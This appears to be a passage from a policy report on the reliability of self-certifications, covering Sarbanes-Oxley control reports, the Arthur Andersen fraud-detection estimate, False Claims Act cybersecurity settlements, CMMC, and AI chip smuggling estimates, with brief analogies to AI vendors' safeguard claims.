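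Suppose 150 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and 75 of them report it. Later, 10 of those 75 restate their accounts, as do 20 of the 75 that did not report it. Only a third of the 30 companies in the restatement sample had reported their weakness, compared with half of all companies that had one. Of the 925 clean reports, 75, or about 8 percent, were false.

Hindsight also makes these reports hard to judge. Once the accounts have turned out to be wrong, it is easy to conclude that the controls must have been weak, but hard to know whether a careful manager could have seen the weakness at the time. Some of the clean reports in the sample were probably honest errors.

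A clean report is much weaker reassurance than it appears, but an adverse one is still a useful warning. A study summarised by the American Accounting Association (2017) found that fraud was later revealed about 80 to 90 percent more often at companies with reported material weaknesses than at companies in general. The link came entirely from weaknesses that created a general opportunity for fraud.

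### With and without the auditor's opinion

The exemption for small companies provides the nearest thing to a comparison of self-certification with outside attestation. Ge, Koester and McVay estimated that about 9.3 percent of exempt companies that reported effective controls actually had ineffective ones. The auditor's opinion lowered this to 5.8 percent, according to the summary in freewritings.law's *Section 404b auditor attestation real costs* (2018).

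On these numbers, the outside opinion eliminated a little over a third of the false clean reports. That improvement is smaller than one might expect from a separate examination by a professional firm. The percentages are estimates of suspected misreporting, since nobody checked the controls inside each company. The exemption also depends on company size, so the comparison is only as reliable as the statistical adjustment for other differences between small companies and larger ones.

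*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) also estimates what the exemption saved and cost. From 2007 to 2014, exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. But companies with undisclosed weaknesses lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not fix them, and the stock market was slower to mark down their shares by a total of $935 million. The $935 million is hardly a loss to society, since whoever sold at the inflated price gained what the buyer lost. But the $719 million alone is almost twice the savings, and it fell on shareholders of the minority of companies that misreported, while shareholders of all exempt companies shared the savings.

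Cunningham (2025) told a House committee that section 404 had shifted attention from the substance of companies' disclosures to the form of control compliance, and that companies had come to design controls so that auditors could audit them. If that is right, a company can improve its control report without making its accounts any more reliable. An AI developer that has to pass an annual audit of its safety framework would be similarly tempted to improve its audit results without making its AI any safer.

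### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Both studies leave open how many false statements are never discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate this. About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen in 2001. When the Enron scandal broke late that year, Andersen's other clients fell under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old problems. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

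In *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies could not have anticipated the later scrutiny when the misconduct began, so it can't have deterred them.

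Let f be the prevalence of fraud among companies, and d its detection rate in normal times. The method needs two assumptions. The first is that f was the same for Andersen's clients as for everybody else's. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients. The share of companies exposed is then f × d among the others and f × 1 among the Andersen group. Dividing one by the other eliminates the unknown f:

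(f × d) ÷ (f × 1) = d

Dyck and colleagues made this comparison for four kinds of misconduct. They published totals and ratios, from which the counts for each group follow.

| Kind of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 of 353 | 14 of 2,404 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 of 353 | 117 of 2,404 | 34% |
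| Securities fraud class actions | 15 of 353 | 48 of 2,404 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 13 of 353 | 46 of 2,404 | 52% |

They trust the first two rows most, because new auditors are well placed to find accounting problems but not, say, a price-fixing scheme that the company failed to disclose. Pooling those two rows gives an estimated detection rate of 33 percent, or two undetected frauds for every detected one, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of 24 to 45 percent.

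### Do the assumptions hold?

The estimate assumes that every fraud at former Andersen clients came to light, which is almost certainly false. If new auditors missed some of the old frauds, the true detection rate is below a third and more fraud stays hidden. In about a quarter of cases, the Andersen partner in charge moved to the new audit firm and kept the client, which probably made the new auditors less likely to find old frauds. Greater vigilance at all companies after Enron also makes the estimated detection rate too high, because it raised detection in the comparison group above its normal level.

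The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies matters more, because if it is wrong, hidden fraud is less common than estimated. If Andersen's clients were one and a half times as likely to commit fraud, the detection rate would be 50 percent instead of 33. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures over the three years before the scandal. Auditors had exposed fraud at 1.9 percent of Andersen's clients and 2.0 percent of the others. Restatements were somewhat more common at Andersen's clients (16.4 against 13.7 percent), but the difference could be due to chance.

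Comparing exposed frauds is a weak test, since a lax auditor could have had more fraudulent clients and exposed fewer of them. Four of the eight measures avoid this problem by using two scores that predict manipulation from patterns in the published accounts, whether or not anyone has caught the company. Andersen's clients did not score worse on these measures than other auditors' clients.

As a further check, the economists repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have worn off. If Andersen's clients were worse, more misconduct should still have turned up among them. If misconduct was only being discovered sooner because of the scrutiny, less should have turned up. Enforcement cases and restatements occurred at nearly the same rate in both groups. Class actions were still more common among former Andersen clients, with a ratio of 0.63, but there were only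 53 cases in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

The small number of frauds is a bigger weakness, because the 29 percent figure depends on seven cases at former Andersen clients. Andersen had unusually many clients in communications and transport. Dropping that sector raises the estimate to 59 percent, which means four of the seven cases came from it. Dyck and colleagues say their results are substantially unchanged when they leave out individual industries. This is fair for restatements, where the estimate moves only from 34 to 36 percent, but not for fraud exposed through auditors. The evidence that about a third of cases come to light is therefore much firmer for wrong accounts than for deliberate fraud.

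### From a detection rate to a total

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

3.4% ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10%

The 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate runs from 7 to 14 percent. The calculation divides a figure from class actions by a detection rate from auditor-exposed fraud and restatements. Using the 47 percent detection rate for class actions instead would give an estimate of about 7 percent. For restatements, the same method implies that 41 percent of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year. Dyck and colleagues warn against reading this as severe misreporting, since many of the errors may have been inconsequential.

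"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled out of court and no judge or jury ruled on whether anyone intended to deceive. The figures count companies per year, but a single company signs several certificates each year.

Other methods have produced very different numbers. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs that put the share of companies that manage their earnings to misrepresent performance at 18 percent. They also cite a statistical model by Zakolyukina, which implied that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6 percent of the manipulation is discovered. Much of the difference comes from what each researcher counted, since adjusting earnings within the limits of accounting judgement is far more common than fraud.

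Nearly all the misconduct behind the Andersen estimate began before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect, so the estimate can't show whether personal certification made executives more honest. Dyck and colleagues calculate only how much the law would have to reduce fraud to justify its cost. Complying cost companies about $19.9 billion a year, and each percentage-point drop in the share of companies committing fraud would save shareholders about $25 billion. A drop from 10 to 9 percent would therefore have been enough.

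### Was silence punished?

Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, only 134, about 20 percent, had previously reported material weaknesses in their financial controls, according to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015). Rice, Weber and Wu used these companies to test whether executives have more reason to report a weakness if hiding it is risky.

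The 134 companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to face penalties than those that had not, according to a release from the American Accounting Association, which published the research. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth*, found similar but weaker evidence for SEC sanctions. They argue that managers can more easily plead ignorance of a weakness if they never reported it. They suggest that this may be why most restatements come from companies that had claimed effective controls.

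Another explanation is that companies with the worst problems were more likely both to admit them and to get into trouble. Either way, the study gives executives little reason to expect trouble if they don't disclose problems.

The best-known prosecution over an executive's personal certification also failed. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. In 2003 federal prosecutors charged its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with crimes that included certifying false accounts. He was the first chief executive to face that charge under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. One of them, Weston Smith, had admitted to making a false certification.

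Nobody seriously disputed that the accounts were false. The defence argued that subordinates had committed the fraud and hidden it from Scrushy, and in June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, an Alabama judge in a shareholder lawsuit found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The shareholders had to show only that their claims were more likely than not to be true, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in the criminal trial. The signature was meant to stop chief executives from pleading ignorance, but the prosecution still had to prove what Scrushy knew.

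### Who checks the auditors?

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a body to inspect audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years, re-examining parts of selected audits. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The auditor's claim to have checked properly was therefore unfounded, even if the company's accounts were correct.

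In 2025 inspectors reviewed 780 audits by 143 firms and found such deficiencies in 23 percent, down from 38 percent in 2024 (Jha, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, 2026). The rate was 46 percent in 2023 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). The combined rate was 8 percent for the "Big Four", which audit companies making up about 80 percent of the American stock market by value, and 58 percent for foreign firms outside the global networks.

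These rates don't apply to all audits. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) points out that the PCAOB picks most of its cases for their risk and only some at random. The rate for a random sample would probably be lower.

It is also unclear how much of the recent improvement is real. The Big Four's rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024, and then to 8 percent. Ernst & Young, whose own rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's fall at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent.

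Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, reduced its budget and required staff cuts. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and can ask the board to remove findings, and the four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. However, among foreign members of the global networks that the PCAOB inspects, the deficiency rate rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent.

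The law keeps the draft reports secret, so the public can't see whether any findings disappeared. But audit firms may disclose the drafts to their clients' audit committees (the board members who oversee a company's accounts), and Kramer urges those committees to ask.

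## What do False Claims Act cases show about contractors' certifications?

The False Claims Act lets the government bring a civil suit against a company that uses a false statement to get federal money. The government's task is easier than the one prosecutors faced in the HealthSouth case, because the standard of proof is lower and it only has to show that the company was reckless. Congress passed the Act during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent contractors. The Act also allows qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered.

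### What the government has to prove

The plaintiff must show that a company asked the government for money, that the request or a statement supporting it was false, that the company knew this, and that the falsehood was material. Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the plaintiff does not have to prove an intent to defraud. An executive who certified a filter without asking whether it was switched on could therefore be liable, while a company that tested the filter carefully and missed a fault should not be. A falsehood is material if it tends to influence, or could influence, the decision to pay.

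A company that loses a False Claims Act case pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, in recent years roughly $14,000 to $28,000. Every invoice can count as a claim. Suppose a software vendor bills an agency $100,000 a month for two years while falsely certifying a safeguard. If the court decides that the missing safeguard made the product worth a quarter less, the loss is $600,000 and the trebled damages are $1.8 million. The 24 invoices add between $336,000 and $672,000. If the court instead decides that the agency received nothing of value, the trebled damages alone are $7.2 million, so both sides have a strong incentive to argue about what the safeguard was worth.

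### How a false certification becomes a false claim

The invoices in that example might be accurate, since the vendor did supply the software. If the vendor also signed a statement that it met the contract's security terms, that statement is false. The case is harder if the vendor only submits the invoices and doesn't disclose that it violated those terms.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company's bill can be false if it makes specific representations about what the company provided, and if leaving out the breach of a material requirement makes them misleading half-truths. The case concerned a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many of the staff lacked the required licences or supervision. A teenager had died after treatment there. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes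 for specific kinds of therapy and staff.

The same ruling set a demanding test for materiality. An agency can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. If the agency knows about a breach and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the breach wasn't material. A contractor therefore has a good defence if officials knew that its safeguards were incomplete and renewed the contract anyway.

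*SuperValu* (2023) concerned what a company must know to be liable for a false claim. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes, and whistleblowers accused them of reporting prices higher than those most customers paid. A lower court had sided with the pharmacies because their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable, whatever they had believed at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and held that whether a company knew its claim was false depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim.

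This matters for any vaguely worded promise, such as the AI vendor's promise to screen "all traffic". If the vendor's managers believed when they sent the invoice that the phrase covered their own staff's traffic, the vendor can't defend itself with a narrower reading that its lawyers find later. A court would still have to decide what the phrase meant.

### Defence contractors' security scores

Defence contractors' cybersecurity certifications are probably the closest match to AI vendors' claims about safeguards. The contractor states that protections are in place, the evidence is inside its own systems, and the product it delivers looks the same whether or not the statement is true.

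Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must implement 110 security controls from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. They also score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A contractor starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for most missing controls, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A contractor that has implemented none of the controls gets the lowest possible score, −203.

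MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, which meant it had lost 6 of the 313 points. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, which meant it had lost 252 points, about four fifths of the total. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database for another 11 months.

During that time MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, filed a qui tam suit against the company and its chief executive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The government served a subpoena in March 2023. In June, MORSECORP replaced the 104 with a score of 57, the legal news site JD Supra reports. The company agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for the main facts, which the Justice Department lists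 in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

MORSECORP's score of 104 was almost certainly wrong when the company reported it, because a company's security is unlikely to deteriorate by 246 points in 18 months. The admitted facts don't show whether somebody lied, guessed or badly misunderstood the controls. After the outside assessment in July 2022, the company could no longer claim not to know the score was wrong. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

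There was no sign that anyone had stolen protected information from MORSECORP. This is reassuring about the harm, but it also suggests that false security scores are hard to detect, since one can stay in a database for years without causing an incident that would prompt anyone to check it.

One pair of scores can't show how inflated other contractors' scores are. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two industry surveys which suggest that contractors have become more confident of their compliance but less able to prove it. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind the surveys, sell compliance products and services, and a survey of confidence is a poor substitute for an inspection. The Defense Department could get better evidence by assessing randomly chosen contractors itself and comparing the results with their scores on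 file.

### Settlements and what they establish

The Justice Department announced an initiative against cybersecurity fraud by contractors in 2021. The MORSECORP settlement was the initiative's ninth, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), and the two largest until then were for $11 million each. Two more settlements followed in the autumn of 2026.

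| Company and date | Period of the alleged breaches | Payment | Whistleblower and reward | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | 2018 to 2023 | $4.6 million | Head of security, $851,000 | The company admitted the main facts |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | 2020 to 2023 | $2.04 million | Former employee, $375,823 | Allegations only |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | 2018 to 2024 | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity, $2.35 million | Allegations only; the parent company says there was no admission of liability |

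ILC had contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, the government alleged that ILC stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and failed to write and update security plans for each of its systems. Ingersoll Rand, an industrial manufacturer, bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and says it learned of the problem afterward and had fixed it by October. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, calls the settlement the largest reported in a series of cybersecurity cases over the past two years.

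The Honeywell case was narrower. It concerned whether one of the company's networks met the same 110-control standard, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

A settlement is not a finding of liability. A company facing triple damages and years of legal costs may settle a case it could have won, and the government may accept a modest sum for a strong case because a trial is slow and uncertain. Among the three, only MORSECORP's score is a proven false attestation. The other two remain allegations, however large the payment. So do the claims against Raytheon and the buyer of its cybersecurity business, which jointly settled for $8.4 million over conduct alleged to have occurred between 2015 and 2021, according to the Justice Department.

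In all three cases in the table, the person who sued had worked at the company, and at least two had run its security. Each received about 18 percent of the settlement in their case. The alleged breaches lasted from under four years to about six. There were only nine settlements between 2021 and early 2025, in an industry with many thousands of contractors. This could mean either that most scores are honest or that few security chiefs are willing to sue their employer.

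### The halted move to outside certification

The Defense Department had planned to stop relying on contractors' scores of their own cybersecurity. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme was meant to require many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor before they could win contracts involving sensitive information.

In the first phase, which began on November 10, 2025, contractors still assess themselves but must make more formal statements. Under the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a contractor with only basic contract information assesses itself every year against 15 requirements. One with more sensitive information assesses itself every three years against the 110 controls. Both must also affirm every year that they still comply. The second group may have some gaps at first but must close them within 180 days.

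The outside assessments were due to begin with the second phase on November 10, 2026, but the Department of War suspended that phase on July 13. It explained in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of the defence industry. This objection is serious for a small machine shop that makes aircraft parts. Agencies also had to remove requirements for outside assessments from active contracts and calls for bids, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). The duty to protect the information did not change.

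The department set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days and asked companies for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That majority was to be expected, since the responses came from contractors affected by the programme. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, criticised the programme for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside certification remained on hold.

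For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of inspections by its own staff. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a guide for contractors, notes that a signed affirmation is a representation to the government, so enforcement now depends even more on whether self-assessments are accurate. A false affirmation can still lead to a suit, but usually only if someone inside the company comes forward.

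### How a qui tam suit works

The whistleblower, called a relator, files a complaint in the government's name. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case or leave the relator to pursue it alone. The department can also ask the court to dismiss the case over the relator's objection, and the judge must agree in nearly all circumstances. A successful relator usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered.

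Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened another 401 investigations on its own. Qui tam suits produced $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the total, leaving at most about $1.1 billion for everything else, including defence.

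Not all of that money has reached the government, because the total includes judgments under appeal. One is a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Suits that the government had declined to take over produced $2.3 billion, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026). The Janssen verdict probably makes up most of that sum, so a reversal on appeal could make those suits look much less productive.

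### Is it constitutional?

Some judges think the Constitution bars private people from suing in the government's name. The leading case began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to collect higher payments. The defendants argued that the Act's qui tam provisions, which allow such suits, were unconstitutional. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle agreed. She ruled that a relator, the private person who sues, exercises so much government power that she counts as an officer of the United States, whom the president or another authorised official must appoint. Mizelle dismissed the case because nobody had appointed Zafirov.

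On September 1, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, reversed that ruling. An officer must hold a "continuing" position, and the judges found that a relator doesn't. Her role ends with her case, she receives at most one payment, and nobody can succeed her in the job, although her estate carries on the claim if she dies. With this opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), the court joined the four other appeals courts it cites on this question.

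The ruling is narrow, as Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026) explains, and leaves two other arguments for Mizelle to decide. One is that the president can't properly supervise relators and so can't carry out the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The other is that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, including the power to sue for the United States. The government can take over or end a relator's case, which is a fairly good answer to the first argument but a weaker answer to the second, because the relator still starts the case without anyone's permission.

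Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that three Supreme Court justices (Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett) have expressed interest in the question, and that two judges on another appeals court have criticised the provisions. Janssen is raising the same challenge in its appeal. If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases, but insiders could no longer start a case, which the security cases above suggest would be a serious loss.

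### Weak suits and more dismissals

The reward also attracts people with no inside knowledge. One investor-backed group was formed to bring qui tam suits, and in 2016 and 2017 its affiliates filed 11 against 38 defendants, including several drug companies. They alleged that the drug companies had offered free nursing services to win prescriptions. The Justice Department declined to take over the suits and later asked courts to dismiss those still pending, arguing that the services were lawful and the allegations had no merit. Texas then pursued the same theory under its own law and collected nearly $80 million from Gilead and AstraZeneca, according to Morrison Foerster's *FCA Enforcement Monthly* (2026). Because Texas collected the money through settlements, the payments don't prove that the Justice Department was wrong.

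The Justice Department has recently encouraged its lawyers to dismiss more suits, including some it had previously left alone. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the change, expects the department to use this power "more aggressively". He attributes the growth in filings partly to people who use AI and data analytics to search for signs of fraud. Perkins has since joined a law firm to lead its False Claims Act practice, so he has a stake in the issue, but the concern about these filings is reasonable. If software makes plausible complaints easy to produce, officials will have less time for each one and could dismiss a good case along with the bad ones.

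This problem is likely to be worse in health care, where billing data can reveal odd patterns to outsiders. Outsiders can see much less evidence of whether a contractor encrypted its files or an AI vendor ran its filter, because that evidence is in private logs. Federal courts also require a fraud complaint to describe the alleged fraud in detail, which is difficult without a source inside the company.

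### When could the Act reach an AI vendor?

The False Claims Act could apply if a vendor sold a model to a federal agency and knowingly made a false statement that mattered to the sale or the payment. For example, a contract might require a filter for requests about biological weapons. If the vendor's engineers switch the filter off and the vendor then certifies that it is running, each later invoice could be a false claim. The Act could also cover a fabricated evaluation result in a bid, if the agency relied on that result when it chose the model.

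Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed in 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold the government machines whose software had security flaws, and that it lacked adequate systems for finding and fixing them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The settlement left the allegations unproven, but the case is a partial precedent for AI vendors because it concerned the security of the product itself. That is closer to a claim about an AI model than MORSECORP's claims about its own network were.

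Vague contract terms, such as the federal requirement of ideological neutrality, will be harder to enforce. Under *SuperValu*, an internal message admitting that the model does not meet the requirement could still damage the vendor's defense. The current administration has used the Act against companies over diversity policies that it considers discriminatory. One of them, the consulting company Accenture, paid $25 million in September 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. A vendor that signs a neutrality clause therefore takes some risk that a later administration will interpret it differently.

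Most statements that AI vendors publish fall outside the Act because they involve no request for federal money. California's Attorney General would handle a false claim in a safety framework required by the state's SB 53, unless the vendor also uses it to win federal business. A bank that buys a model because of an invented test score would have to sue under contract or consumer law. The Act also doesn't cover the promises in the White House accord unless an agency writes them into a contract. Even for a federal sale, the vendor could defend itself by showing that officials knew about the weakness and kept paying. AI vendors could often use that defence, since agencies may well keep using a model after researchers have publicly shown how to get around its safeguards.

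## How far can export declarations be trusted?

Emissions certificates, company accounts and security scores mostly describe things that already exist when somebody signs. The signer of an export declaration also makes a promise about where the goods will end up and what the buyer will do with them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers usually need a false statement from somebody to get around the rules.

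### A chain of statements

A controlled export depends on statements by several parties. The exporter classifies the product against the government's list of controlled goods, which determines whether the sale needs a licence. The buyer signs an end-use statement declaring who will use the item, where and for what. Any reseller in between assures its supplier that it has checked its own customers.

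Anyone with the chip's specifications can repeat the classification, but nobody can verify the buyer's promise at signing. The reseller's assurance relies on statements from customers it may never have met.

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, typically sells them to companies that build servers. Those companies then sell the servers, sometimes through several layers of resellers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a case from press reports. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's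 staff came to inspect. The chips went to China some weeks later.

An inspector who visited during those weeks would have found the right chips in the right building. The export papers were also correct about the first leg, to Malaysia. The illegal leg came afterwards, between foreign companies that American investigators can't easily reach. According to Grunewald and Fist, a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it did.

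Exporters have little reason to check who receives their chips further down the supply chain. They face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and the government is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know about a violation. Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards companies for knowing as little as possible about who ends up with their chips.

### How many shipments does anyone check?

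The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, enforces the rules partly through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the foreign buyer. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped.

A check is "favourable" if the buyer is using the goods as the rules require, and "unfavourable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation. It is "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete it, perhaps because the buyer refused access or had disappeared. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the results of 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus. Officers rated 38 of them unfavourable (6 percent) and 94 unverified (14 percent). BIS's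 figure of "almost 20 percent" is the sum of both groups, although an unverified buyer may only have moved office.

The State Department's separate programme for weapons exports has a much higher failure rate. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share fell to less than a third in 2025, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The two programmes cover different goods and choose their own cases, so the gap doesn't show that arms buyers are less honest.

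BIS checks very few shipments to China. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, it selected 642 of 9.35 million shipments to China and Hong Kong for a visit, or about one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The audit also found that 23 of these checks never took place, which BIS managers learned from the auditors. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, arguing that most American exports are outside its authority or harmless, like farm goods. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how many risky shipments went unchecked.

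BIS specialists choose which shipments to check by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand, work that a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". When the auditors interviewed the eight specialists responsible for the Russia checks, most gave no sign of using the bureau's own targeting guide. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

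### Why the failure rate of targeted checks misleads

Suppose a country receives 10,000 controlled shipments. Specialists flag 500 as risky, and buyers divert 100 of those (20 percent) and 95 of the other 9,500 (1 percent). Officers visit 50 of the flagged shipments and find that 10 were diverted. That 20 percent diversion rate is about ten times the rate for all shipments, which is just under 2 percent. The other 185 diversions involved shipments that officers did not visit.

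Targeting is sensible for an agency that wants to catch smugglers, but officers would have to visit some sites at random to estimate how many declarations are false. The example also assumes that officers recognise a diversion when they visit, but smugglers can stage the site to hide it.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Researchers have tried to estimate chip smuggling without inspections. Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In the first, small dealers buy chips through shell companies. Press reports had identified about 70 dealers in China who openly advertised banned chips. Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, which gives a total of fewer than 8,000 chips a year at the low end and 1.8 million at the high end. In the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, ordering in bulk and sending part of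 the order on to China.

The researchers ran the model many times with random values from such ranges. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, they had projected a median of only 12,500 for 2024, even if smugglers made a concerted effort.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates how much computing power was diverted through 2025. It uses H100 equivalents as the unit, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents whose diversion is alleged in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second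 follows the CNAS method of counting dealers in China and gives a median of 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000, as Epoch AI reports it |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

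The three estimates overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model.

Epoch AI's result also depends heavily on the detection rate, which it sets at about 25 percent, with a wide range around it. It based this partly on estimates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. The 33 percent matches the Arthur Andersen estimate described earlier. If that is its origin, the estimate of smuggled chips in 2025 rests in part on how quickly new auditors found old accounting frauds after Enron. Borrowing a rate is defensible when there is nothing better, but the rate for chip smuggling may differ because smugglers hide different things from different people than finance chiefs do.

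Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged 282,000.

### Dummy servers and other prosecutions

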